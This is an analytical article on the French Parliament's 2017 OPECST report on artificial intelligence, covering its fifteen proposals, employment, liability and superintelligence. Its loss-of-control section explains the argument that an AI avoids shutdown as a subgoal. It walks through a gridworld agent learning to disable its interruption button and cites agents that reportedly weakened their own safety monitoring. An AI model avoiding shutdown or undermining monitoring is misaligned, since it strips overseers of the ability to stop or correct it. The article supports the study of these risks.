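# The French Parliament's 2017 report on artificial intelligence, "Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée"

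## The inquiry and its fifteen proposals

*Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence") is a French parliamentary report on artificial intelligence (AI) by Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot. The Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST) adopted it unanimously on 14 March 2017. De Ganay and Gillot made fifteen proposals, most of them about research, teaching and public information. They advised against strict early legislation on AI research. They also dismissed the prospect of imminent superintelligence, a machine far better than humans at every intellectual activity, as fantasy. A year later, the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani published a better-known report, which prepared the national AI strategy.

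### The Office and its procedure

By OPECST's own account, debates in the early 1980s on nuclear power, space and cable networks persuaded French members of Parliament that they could not judge the government's technological choices for themselves. Parliament responded by unanimously passing the law of 8 July 1983, which gives OPECST the task of informing members about scientific and technological options before they decide. Eighteen deputies and eighteen senators sit on the Office, in proportion to the size of the political groups. The presidency alternates between the chambers every three years, according to the Assemblée nationale, and a council of 24 outside experts advises the members.

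The members conduct the inquiry themselves and question specialists, but the 2017 report is best read as the work of the two politicians who signed it.

The Office cannot choose its own subjects; only members of Parliament may submit them, according to EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies. After receiving the formal request, called a referral (*saisine*), the Office names two of its members as rapporteurs to conduct the inquiry and write the report. Several studies have paired a deputy with a senator, a member of the majority with one of the opposition, and a woman with a man, according to OPECST (2019).

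The rapporteurs must first give their colleagues a feasibility study. Articles 19 and 20 of the Office's rules require it to cover the state of knowledge, possible lines of research, the chances of useful results in the time available, and the means required. The rapporteurs then recommend dropping the matter, asking for a reworded question, or starting a full programme of study. A full study involves hearings, travel, a draft, and a meeting at which the members discuss the text and vote. By June 2023 the Office had published 240 reports in this and other forms (OPECST, 2023).

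### Six months of work

The Senate's economic affairs committee referred the subject of AI to the Office on 29 February 2016. About two weeks later AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, completed a 4–1 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The rapporteurs, whom the Office appointed on 18 May, took the match as proof that the question was a good one. De Ganay was a deputy from the Loiret for the right-wing party Les Républicains, and Gillot was a Socialist senator from the Val-d'Oise. Gillot also chaired the national council for scientific, technical and industrial culture, which probably partly explains the report's emphasis on public education.

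The rapporteurs presented their feasibility study to OPECST on 28 June 2016. The study had to show that nobody had already done the same work. OPECST had looked at robots and the law, digital health, data in farming and drones over nuclear plants, but never at AI as a whole. Elsewhere, the rapporteurs found two comparable efforts, both European and chiefly about robots: a draft report on civil-law rules by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, and a 2012 proposal for a green paper by the association euRobotics.

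Hearings began in September. Parliament stopped work at the end of February 2017 for the presidential and legislative elections, with Senate elections to follow. That left de Ganay and Gillot a little over six months, which they called very short for a subject of this size. They described the report as exploratory work for others to continue.

In September 2016 the rapporteurs met researchers from two large brain-simulation projects in Geneva and attended a week's seminar on AI ethics at Arcachon. In December they went to London, Oxford and Cambridge. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they met Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Miles Brundage. In Cambridge they visited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the last week of January 2017 they travelled across the United States, meeting Senator Ted Cruz and the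 military research agency DARPA in Washington, and Google, Apple and Facebook in California. On the same trip they visited the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the January 2015 open letter on the dangers of AI, and OpenAI, then barely a year old, where they met Jack Clark and Catherine Olsson. Their last trip was to Brussels, in February.

The rapporteurs met several people who worked professionally on the risk of losing control of AI. In Paris they also heard from the French association against artificial intelligence, which wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research. As far as de Ganay knew, it was the only association of its kind in the world.

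The public part of the inquiry was a day of round tables at the Senate on 19 January 2017. On Facebook, 97,182 people watched it live and 8,600 had watched the recording by the end of the month, when the Senate's own site had counted 1,839 viewings. The rapporteurs called this a record audience for the Senate, though the figures don't measure how long people watched. The parliamentary television channel made a special programme from the hearings the next day.

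OPECST printed the full record in a second volume, together with replies to a consultation run by the Paris Machine Learning meetup. De Ganay thought the French AI community was active mostly in meetups like this one, which had 5,205 members. The official French association for AI had about 300, and he found it rather inward-looking.

### What the rapporteurs left out, and why they began with ethics

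With six months to work, the rapporteurs divided the subject into nine fields and focused on five: public research, private research, philosophy and ethics, politics and law, and education. They gave industry and finance less attention because other parliamentary bodies knew those fields better. They thought medicine deserved its own report, so they used it mainly for examples. They discussed transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human nature through technology, only where it overlapped with ethics.

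The report excludes military uses altogether, on the grounds that regulating weapons was largely an international matter and that secrecy would have made information extremely hard to get. Both reasons are fair, but the exclusion leaves a large gap in a report about keeping AI under control.

The rapporteurs started with ethics because it touched every other subject, so they could move from it to research funding, liability or schools as needed. They also said that starting there let them avoid the temptation to draw up binding legal rules, which might fix moral precepts in law and slow innovation. At the end of the inquiry, they wrote that they were "still not convinced" that legislation was urgent. De Ganay told his colleagues that the two of them had approached the work without preconceptions, but the word "still" suggests that they had doubted the urgency of legislation from the start.

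### The fifteen proposals

The official English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the three headings of the French title. In shortened form the proposals are these:

| Heading | No. | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1 | Avoid excessive legal constraints on AI research; prefer European or international rules to national ones |
| | 2 | Encourage safe, transparent and fair algorithms and robots; draw up a charter |
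| | 3 | Teach the ethics of AI and robotics in specialised degree courses |
| | 4 | Have a national ethics institute lead the public debate |
| | 5 | Support workers through ambitious continuing training |
| Useful | 6 | Restore basic research and strengthen public research |
| | 7 | Encourage European industrial champions |
| | 8 | Direct research investment towards social benefit |
| | 9 | Widen university teaching; create at least one international centre of excellence |
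| | 10 | Organise the research community through national prize competitions |
| | 11 | Promote diversity and the place of women in AI research |
| Demystified | 12 | Give AI and robotics a place in school computing lessons |
| | 13 | Inform the public through campaigns, a trade fair and television |
| | 14 | Explain the practical consequences of AI and robots |
| | 15 | Watch for sensational and alarmist uses of the idea of AI |

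Six of the fifteen proposals (3, 5, 9, 12, 13 and 14) concern education of some kind. Only the first two deal directly with what researchers may do or how a system should behave. In those, the rapporteurs asked for a charter, emergency stops and activity logs.

The ethics institute is among the more concrete ideas. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, already had a legal duty to lead reflection on digital ethics. De Ganay and Gillot wanted a broader body, open to the social sciences, associations and non-governmental organisations, that would run the public debate, coordinate research into why algorithms produce the results they do, and make proposals to government. Companies could help the state fund it, and the model was the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had formed in September 2016. At the adoption meeting, de Ganay wondered whether the technology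 giants' ethics initiatives were meant to distract from privacy and the use of data, but he gave them the benefit of the doubt. The proposal contains no rule to keep the institute independent of corporate donors.

Proposal 5 concerns training. The rapporteurs wanted employers to send staff on courses during working hours, perhaps every five years. They wanted universities to teach ethics through workshops and debates, because they saw little use in a lecture course that students simply attend and pass.

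Most of the money would have gone to the proposals under "useful". The rapporteurs wanted grants to last longer than the usual three to five years, and they worried that the government's own AI initiative, France IA, would split funding between narrow subfields such as vision, learning and robotics. They also wanted large labelled databases, in which each item carries the description a learning program needs. These could cover the French language, the job market and health records with names removed, and possible partners included the national library, the health insurance fund and the public employment service. The prize competitions of proposal 10, modelled on DARPA's contests in the United States, would then use these databases.

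De Ganay and Gillot did not estimate the cost of their proposals themselves. They cited an estimate from Bertrand Braunschweig, who directed the Saclay centre of Inria, the national computer science institute. He put the cost at about 100 million euros a year for ten years, or a billion euros in total, from public and private sources. Inria would presumably have received a good share of that money. The rapporteurs did not break the sum down by proposal.

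The rapporteurs took Airbus as their model for industry and Quaero as a warning. France conceived Quaero in 2004 as a European project to search images, sound and video as well as text, launched it in 2008 with German support, and abandoned it in 2013, when Google still had a near-monopoly on search. The rapporteurs acknowledged that building another Airbus might mean reopening European competition law, which they considered very restrictive on mergers, but they did not pursue the point. They also suggested unspecified "protections" for French companies and laboratories, because they worried about losing people. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat had told them that for several years every graduate of the specialised master's courses at the École normale supérieure had left France on finishing.

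Proposal 9 was partly an answer to this. France already had 138 courses on AI or related techniques and 16 master's degrees more or less devoted to it. The rapporteurs also wanted one to three centres of excellence, built around existing strengths such as Inria and the LAAS robotics laboratory in Toulouse. A centre could be spread across several sites. If no new centre proved possible, they would accept the much more modest goal of better coordination between the existing ones.

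The report proposed directing research funding toward socially beneficial uses of AI in health, disability, care for dependent people and disaster response. Applied AI should not be only about high-frequency trading, it said, acknowledging that this was a caricature. It also noted that women held 28% of jobs in the digital sector, compared with 48% in the rest of the economy, and that many of the women in the digital sector had secretarial jobs.

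The "demystified" proposals are based on the view that public resistance to AI came largely from baseless visions of catastrophe. They call for school lessons, because computing was still mostly an optional subject, as well as educational television and a French trade fair modelled on the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. One programme the rapporteurs recommended, *La Faute à l'algo*, explains real software failures through a comic premise set in 2098, after algorithms have taken control of society. The rapporteurs presumably liked the explanations, but the programme is an odd choice beside proposal 15.

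That last proposal is to be vigilant about "spectacular and alarmist" portrayals of AI and robots. The suggested measures are mild. The advertising industry's self-regulatory body would check advertisements, companies would sign a non-binding charter against using "AI" as a sales label, and journalism schools would be told about the value of balance. The rapporteurs insisted on freedom of expression and artistic creation, but they were more willing to mention legislation for portrayals of AI than for AI research. They wrote that the options could draw on existing laws as well as professional codes.

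### Jobs, robots and social contributions

De Ganay told the Office that forecasts of job losses ran from 9% to 47%. Both figures are estimates of the share of jobs that automation threatens, not forecasts of how many will vanish. The low figure, an average across OECD member countries, comes from a 2016 study for the OECD by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn. The high one, for the United States, comes from 2013 work by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. The estimates differ largely because Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while the OECD team looked at the tasks people do within them.

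Estimates for France varied just as widely. In 2014 the consultancy Roland Berger put 42% of occupations at high risk and projected that three million jobs would be lost by 2025. In January 2017 the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, an official advisory council on employment, found that fewer than 10% of existing jobs combined enough vulnerabilities to be endangered, though half might change considerably in content. De Ganay and Gillot preferred the council's study because it was detailed and analysed jobs task by task, using a national survey of working conditions.

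The rapporteurs admitted that personal conviction ultimately decides such questions. They were optimistic, and believed that the new technologies would increase the total number of jobs over time. Their best evidence was the council's review of sixteen studies of past innovation, in which jobs created indirectly by new products had more than made up for jobs destroyed by new processes. This is respectable evidence about the past, but whether it applies to AI was the point in dispute, and de Ganay conceded at the adoption meeting that the overall balance was unknown.

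The rapporteurs' one declared disagreement arose from this. Gillot suggested a levy on robots and autonomous software where they replace human jobs. It would come on top of existing social contributions and fund unemployment, health and old-age insurance, not the general state budget. She argued that if machines took over more and more low-value tasks, Parliament had to ask how the social accounts would balance. She considered her proposal more precise than the "robot tax" then under discussion. That idea had followed the first version of Delvaux's report. The European Parliament had rejected it in February 2017, and Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate for president, was campaigning on it.

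De Ganay opposed any such charge because he thought it would send a bad signal and discourage research, innovation and business. He said that value added tax and corporation tax already applied to automated activity, and that if they missed some of it, the remedy was to widen their base.

Gillot's version still seems open to his objection. When a colleague brought up Hamon's tax, she rejected it because it would send a negative signal for AI research. But a levy on robots costs a company the same whether the money goes to the Treasury or to the pension funds, so her distinction changes who benefits without changing the incentive. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the Office's president, raised the more basic difficulty of distinguishing a robot from an ordinary machine. The levy also fits poorly with the two rapporteurs' shared optimism about employment. If total employment grows, the contributions paid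 on wages will probably grow too, and the shortfall Gillot wanted to cover may never occur.

She described it as a line of thought for later, and de Ganay said that even "disagreement" was too strong a word. Le Déaut advised discussing the subject only in the body of the report, not in the proposals. In the published report, it appears in the chapter on the labour market, and proposal 5 covers only training.

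### The vote

The meeting of 14 March 2017 was friendly, and the objections were mostly about scope. Bruno Sido, the first vice-president, accepted everything except proposal 5 and part of proposal 11. He objected to proposal 5 because social and tax questions belonged to other committees. He also said that he knew of no sexism in science and that the Americans hire the best from anywhere. Fabienne Keller replied by quoting her old physics teacher, who said that the number of women in science is a product of factors all smaller than one. She said that women made up 24% of robotics researchers and that positive discrimination might help.

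Keller and Le Déaut found the proposals too focused on France for a subject they all called international. Le Déaut wondered about an international convention, perhaps under UNESCO, like the one on biomedicine signed at Oviedo. De Ganay replied that proposals 1, 2 and 7 were already European. Gillot agreed that Europe was the right level but had come back from Brussels disappointed, saying of the Commission's staff that "we were better informed than they were". Delphine Bataille asked how French public investment and computing facilities compared with those of other countries, but the minutes record no figures in reply.

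The rapporteurs wanted the Office to keep following AI in 2017 and 2018. Le Déaut reminded them that they would first have to be re-elected and that the Office would need a new referral. He also asked for a line in the conclusion affirming that every robot must stay under human control. Gillot agreed, but the printed conclusion does not include it. The members then adopted the report unanimously, subject to drafting corrections.

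## Superintelligence and loss of control

The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, held that denying the possibility of strong AI "makes no sense", and that nobody can show scientifically when it will arrive. By strong AI they meant a machine with general intelligence like a human's and, in some passages, consciousness. In their English summary, they nevertheless called the imminence of superintelligence "just a fantasy". They thought the long-term threat was uncertain.

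The charge of fantasy doesn't follow from the rest of the report's argument. In the full text on the Assemblée nationale website, the rapporteurs call it unreasonable to pronounce on the imminence of strong AI, but they do so themselves a few lines later. They cite Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who thought the date impossible to predict. If nobody can predict the date, nobody can rule out an early one, so his view is a reason to make no prediction rather than to say strong AI is far off.

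Perhaps the report meant only that people predicting imminent superintelligence had no evidence. Its main target was the futurologist Ray Kurzweil, then at Google. According to the report, he expected machines to rival human intelligence by 2020 and overtake it in 2045, but its own footnote gives a narrower prediction for 2020, that computers would match the brain's processing capacity.

The report never defines "short and medium term" in years, so nobody can properly score its forecast. The closest it comes is stating that nothing guarantees a superintelligence "in the coming decades", which is a much weaker claim. Almost ten years later there is no superintelligence, so the forecast was right if the medium term means a decade, but it is too early to tell if it means twenty or thirty years.

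### The grounds for scepticism

One ground was the record of failed predictions. The rapporteurs quoted the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of AI, who recalled that Alan Turing had predicted in 1947 that there would be an intelligent computer by the end of the century. They also quoted the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who listed the fields in which people habitually accuse AI of failing: translation, language understanding, vision, theorem proving, problem solving and robotics. Ganascia called these accusations commonplaces, and most of them are now out of date. The criticism probably still holds most in robotics. On theorem proving, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), by Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners, objects to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks but accepts that AI can now solve major ones.

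Some past judgments also underestimated AI. The rapporteurs noted that a computer victory at Go had seemed impossible because the game was thought to require a subtlety unique to humans. They also quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who blamed the absence of intelligent machines in 2001 partly on researchers' preoccupation with commercial uses of neural networks, the technique that later succeeded.

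The report also pointed to AlphaGo, which it described as perhaps the best Go player ever but unable to talk or tell a cat from a dog, as any human beginner can. This was true, and it was a fair point in 2017, when each system did one thing. It is now the most outdated of these arguments, because the leading systems are no longer narrow in that sense. A single general model can hold a conversation, describe a photograph, translate and write software.

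The rapporteurs based their philosophical argument on John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese sentences. A Chinese speaker outside receives sensible replies and assumes someone inside understands Chinese, but the person is only following rules. Searle concluded that a program can simulate a mind without having one. The rapporteurs found this persuasive and added that emotions and bodily intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation.

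Philosophers still dispute Searle's argument, and better models don't settle it, because he assumed from the start that the person in the room gives correct answers. For the same reason, the argument can't support the rapporteurs' conclusion. If a machine could design weapons or run a company better than people do, it would be just as dangerous without a mind or any understanding. The rapporteurs switched between consciousness and capability, but only capability matters to whether people could lose control.

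By 2017 any free chess program could beat the world champion, but the rapporteurs maintained that a human and a machine working together, a "centaur", still beat every machine. They concluded from this that the future lay in augmented human intelligence. They cited no match results. A human partner probably adds very little to today's chess programs, and even in 2017 the claim could only be true for a time, because the partner contributes less as the machine improves. The general idea that humans and machines complement each other has held up better than the chess example, since people still direct and check what AI systems do in most kinds of work.

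Finally, the rapporteurs had testimony from experts, including Raja Chatila, who directed the robotics institute ISIR in Paris. He said that machines lacked any sense of their own actions, and that a robot could perceive its surroundings without understanding them and could decide only fairly simple, well-modelled problems. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, said that people who didn't know the field's limits had written many of the disaster scenarios. He had also said that there would be no truly intelligent machines until researchers solved unsupervised learning, meaning learning without labelled examples, and that this might take years or several decades. "In truth, we have no idea," he added. Language models now learn most of what they know from unlabelled text, which largely meets LeCun's condition. Software can also now make decisions beyond the limit Chatila described, though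 whether models grasp the meaning of what they do remains as contested as Searle's Chinese room argument.

### The letter of January 2015

The rapporteurs traced the public debate on AI to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released on 11 January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). They found it "striking" that no serious argument supported the letter's warning of a "malicious drift" in AI. The English summary translates the phrase as "malicious misuse", which changes the meaning because misuse is something people do. Gillot told the Office that "ignorant people" had spread the catastrophic visions behind public resistance to AI.

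Neither version of the charge fits the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is about a page long and mentions neither malice nor misuse. Its signatories welcomed the potential benefits, called for research on avoiding "pitfalls", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Nor were they ignorant people. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) put the first signatories at over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. LeCun and Suleyman, two of the rapporteurs' own witnesses for caution about strong AI, both signed, though signing didn't commit them to much, since someone can think strong AI is distant and still want the research.

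The rapporteurs were right on the narrow point that the letter contains no real argument about danger. The argument is in the attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, also met the rapporteurs during their inquiry.

Part of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Suppose a system, which need not be malicious or conscious, chooses whichever actions best complete its task. It will not complete that task if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, so avoiding shutdown is a natural subgoal for almost any task. The same reasoning applies to gaining information, resources and freedom of action, which help with nearly any goal.

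The rest of the argument is about mistaken goals. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designer wanted a clean floor. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, for ever. This is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner, but a slightly wrong goal would be a serious problem in a very capable system that also had a reason to resist correction. The three thought this problem worth studying before such systems existed.

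They argued that a "non-negligible" chance of building such systems in the foreseeable future was enough to justify concern, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. In response to the record of failed predictions, they pointed out that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933.

The insurance comparison doesn't establish how large a premium is justified, and Rutherford's mistake proves no more than Turing's. In 2015 the argument was also almost entirely theoretical, and the three themselves asked for experiments on simple systems that show these subgoals. A sceptic could fairly have called the case speculative. But the claim that there was "no serious argument" is wrong, and the rapporteurs' grounds for scepticism don't answer the argument about shutdown.

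### How soon

The fear of a sudden change has an older source, which the rapporteurs quoted in a footnote. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind, so that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

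The argument is weakest where it moves from "better" machines to an "explosion". If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress may slow down rather than accelerate. Many specialists had doubts of this kind. A panel convened by the main American AI association in 2008–09 reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted this finding in their own document.

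Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute told the rapporteurs at Oxford that strong AI might come sooner than expected. They reported his warning in one sentence and didn't respond to it. They then described an October 2016 Google experiment in which two neural networks developed encryption methods they hadn't been taught, but drew no conclusion from it.

Forecasters now disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the rapporteurs' idea of superintelligence, before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which would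 be an early stage of the self-improvement loop Good described.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. Panelists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Definitions explain some of the gap, because "every occupation" is a strict condition, and the panel answered in April and May. But 90th-percentile professionals are easier to beat than top experts, and the panel still gave a date about twenty years later, so most of the disagreement is probably real.

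The rapporteurs' claim that nobody can demonstrate when superintelligence will arrive has held up well, but their description of its imminence as a "fantasy" has not. Professional forecasters now assign a probability to superintelligence arriving soon, even if they think that probability is low.

### The smokescreen suspicion

De Ganay and Gillot noticed how many ethics initiatives had appeared in Britain and the United States, often with money from technology companies and their founders. They concluded that these initiatives paid too much attention to the danger that a strong AI might wipe out humanity. De Ganay raised the suspicion at the adoption meeting that the initiatives were a smokescreen, but the two reached no verdict on this.

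The suspicion was reasonable, because talking about extinction in thirty years may help a company avoid talking about its advertising business today, but the content of the initiatives doesn't fit it well. The short-term half of the document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark covers unemployment, inequality, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The 23 principles adopted at the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference in January 2017, which the rapporteurs reprinted in full, include people's control over their own data. The rapporteurs did not follow another of the principles, which is to avoid assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus.

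According to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015), Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. The rapporteurs counted 37 projects with the institute's support. One of their examples was AI that can explain its decisions, which they wanted French laboratories to work on too. None of this reveals anyone's motives, since a donation can be both sincere and good publicity.

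The rapporteurs distrusted companies that warned of distant dangers but relied on company employees for reassurance, even though a company has at least as much reason to call its product a harmless tool as to call it a future menace. One of these employees was LeCun, who worked for Facebook. Greg Corrado of Google and Rob High of IBM both told the rapporteurs that AI was better described as a tool for extending human intelligence, which became the report's own conclusion.

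They also wrote, wrongly, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, dated from 2016 and that Russell led it. The institute's director had already signed the letter in January 2015. They probably confused the institute with the centre that Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016.

### Losing control without malice

The rapporteurs took loss of control seriously when it did not involve superintelligence. They described a study by Thierry Berthier, Ganascia and Olivier Kempf of how AI might cause a military crisis. The three researchers assumed a system with no intent to harm, no understanding of its own activity, and only abilities that already existed or were under development. The danger came from a chain of human choices and automatic mechanisms, each harmless on its own. The scenario does not require strong AI, but it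 shares the main premise of the document attached to the 2015 letter, that a machine can do great damage without any intent to do so.

The rapporteurs therefore insisted that people must always be able to stop an AI system or a robot. Proposal 2 calls for physical or virtual "red buttons". They got the idea from a June 2016 *Le Monde* article about Google, but the press had somewhat misunderstood it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that installing a kill switch is technically easy, but it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

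*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a small version of the problem. An agent must cross a grid to reach a goal. The short route passes through a cell that, half the time, stops the agent until the episode ends. On a longer route, the agent can step on a button that disables the interruption. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is worth 50 points and each step takes away one. If the short route takes 6 steps, the agent scores 44 points half the time and zero or less otherwise, an average of at most 22. If the longer route takes 12 steps, it scores 38 every time. An agent that learns to maximise its points will therefore learn to disable the interruption without anyone training it to do so.

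In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong looked for agents that would neither seek nor avoid interruption. They proposed that the human override the agent's action instead of freezing the agent in place. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning estimates the value of the best available action, regardless of what the agent actually did, so an override doesn't lower the estimated value of the route where it happened. Another learning method, Sarsa, estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including overrides, so the agent can learn to avoid places where people intervene. Sarsa and policy-gradient methods need modification, which isn't always possible. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train today's language-model agents, so the 2016 result doesn't automatically keep those agents from learning to avoid interruption.

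The rapporteurs mentioned that a learning agent might learn to prevent its own interruption, but they proposed only the button. They also seem not to have noticed that this remedy came from the research programme whose premise they had called unsupported. Orseau and Armstrong had both signed the 2015 letter, and the document attached to it describes the problem of an agent that avoids its off switch.

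The report warned that stopping a system abruptly with a red button can itself have serious and unpredictable consequences, and that the operator may have to choose quickly between the harm from a malfunction and the harm from a shutdown. Chatila went further, saying that the red button is a good thing, "but it's already too late". He wanted operators to monitor systems constantly and catch deviations before trouble began, all the more because AI systems could have vast and increasingly strategic effects, for example on the electricity supply of a large city.

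This is better advice than the button, but it assumes that the system won't interfere with its monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The cases show agents interfering with oversight during ordinary work, which was only a theoretical possibility in 2017, but they don't establish that the agents were protecting themselves from shutdown.

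### Logs, opacity and biased data

The rapporteurs wanted AI systems to keep logs like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that after a failure investigators could trace the last decisions and the reasons for them. A log can readily record decisions, but the reasons are harder to record because, as the rapporteurs acknowledged, no satisfactory theory explained why deep learning worked so well, and transparency for these systems "remains to be built". They made transparency a research priority and praised TransAlgo, an Inria project for testing algorithms, but thought other laboratories should join in.

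They also recommended choosing the more transparent of two technologies when both perform equally well. Their example was the Bayesian network, which represents probabilities in a form that people can inspect. This recommendation would seldom apply, because developers chose deep learning for its better performance.

The report states that a learning algorithm reproduces whatever discrimination its training data contain, often invisibly. The algorithm cannot detect the problem itself, and the report quotes a researcher who called algorithms "stupid". It blames the bias mostly on the data rather than the algorithm, and concludes that only deliberate research would reveal it.

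De Ganay and Gillot said they weren't sure anyone could build systems as safe, transparent and fair as they wanted. They proposed these qualities as goals for a charter of good practice.

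## Legislation, the Villani report and the fate of the proposals

The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, proposed a charter because they didn't want a statute. Their proposal 1 warns against heavy legal constraints on AI research, and their reasons were mainly economic. They argued that strict rules would raise the cost of compliance and of bringing products to market, and would make the sector less innovative and less profitable. They also rejected wide use of the precautionary principle, which lets a state restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, because they thought it was the easy way out and contrary to the scientific spirit. In their view, France could not rival the United States, China or Japan directly, but it had a strong position in research that it could lose.

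The rapporteurs also expected any answer to become outdated quickly, and wanted Parliament to revisit their proposals as discoveries and uses changed. Legislators can revise a charter more easily than a law, which fits the rapporteurs' fear of fixing moral precepts too early. But if Parliament waits to legislate, the technology can advance faster than the law.

De Ganay told the Office that there was no "gaping legal void" and that the law protected people well enough for now. Rodolphe Gélin and Olivier Guilhem, the scientific and legal directors of the robot maker Aldebaran, later SoftBank Robotics, had said the same. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in saying so, but official bodies abroad largely agreed. In October 2016 the White House found existing regulation sufficient for now. A House of Commons committee thought it too early for sector-wide rules, although it wanted scrutiny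 of the legal and ethical questions to begin immediately.

The rapporteurs nevertheless found several gaps in the law. The French highway code required every moving vehicle to have a driver and held that driver liable for accidents, which makes little sense when the driver doesn't control the car. The government was already working on this, so they did not pursue it. In 2013 France's highest civil court had ruled that Google was not liable for its automatic search suggestions, because an automatic process does not express the company's intent. The rapporteurs had no definitive answer on who owns a work made with AI, except that the machine does not. Existing law could probably cover most ordinary accidents, but not several of the cases specific to AI.

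Parliament had also just legislated on algorithms. Under a law of 7 October 2016, an administration that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must say so and, on request, explain the algorithm's rules. The rapporteurs recognised that opaque systems would make such explanations hard to give.

The rapporteurs' boldest regulatory idea is in a footnote. Once companies planned to sell autonomous AI systems on a mass scale, the state could require a period of tests and observation before authorising them, as it does for medicines. This is technically compatible with proposal 1, which is about research. But their economic arguments for that proposal were mostly about products, and a medicine-style regime would be among the most expensive rules a product can face. The rapporteurs never settled whether they wanted to protect research or products from regulation.

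The rapporteurs consistently argued that any constraint should be European or, better, international, because a purely national rule would discourage research in France without restraining anyone else.

### Who pays when a robot does harm

The rapporteurs identified four existing liability regimes that might cover accidents caused by robots, such as when a household robot that has learned its way around its owner's flat knocks down a visitor.

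Under the rules on defective products, the manufacturer pays if the robot lacked the safety that people can legitimately expect. The injured visitor need not prove that anyone was at fault. These rules work for a badly made robot, but the association euRobotics had argued in its 2012 green paper that they don't suit a robot that learns and is therefore somewhat unpredictable. It looked instead to two older regimes, under which the owner could be liable for damage the robot causes, as a keeper is for a dog or parents are for a child.

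The fourth regime covers damage done by things, a category that includes robots in French law. It applies only where product liability doesn't, and it holds the thing's "keeper" liable, meaning whoever has the use, direction and control of it. The lawyers Arnaud Touati and Gary Cohen pointed out that the owner uses the robot but may have little control over it beyond turning it on or off. Gélin and Guilhem asked whether the keeper was then the designer of the AI or the owner who had trained it.

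De Ganay and Gillot suggested a "chain of responsibility" in which the maker of the robot's body, the designer of its AI, the user and the owner would each bear a share, depending on how the accident happened. The principle is sensible, but they did not explain how a court would fix the shares or whom the injured visitor should sue first, which leaves the victim with much of the uncertainty. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could pay the visitor and then argue with the others over their shares. The rapporteurs thought it worth considering for robots, and eventually necessary for driverless cars throughout the European Union. The French insurers' federation told them that it was too early to say.

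### Robots as legal persons

Four weeks before the Office voted, the European Parliament had taken a more interventionist line. Its resolution of 16 February 2017, based on Mady Delvaux's report, asked the European Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics. Members had tabled more than 500 amendments and weakened the text, but it still called for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for accidents with driverless cars, a code of ethics for researchers and designers, and a European agency for robotics and AI. It also asked the Commission to consider, in the long term, a special legal status for robots that would clarify who is liable for damage. The Commission did not have to comply, but it had to explain any refusal.

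Although the rapporteurs opposed legislation, they agreed with parts of the resolution, particularly on insurance. They objected that the resolution confused physical robots with software, and they rejected legal personality for robots as either baseless or premature.

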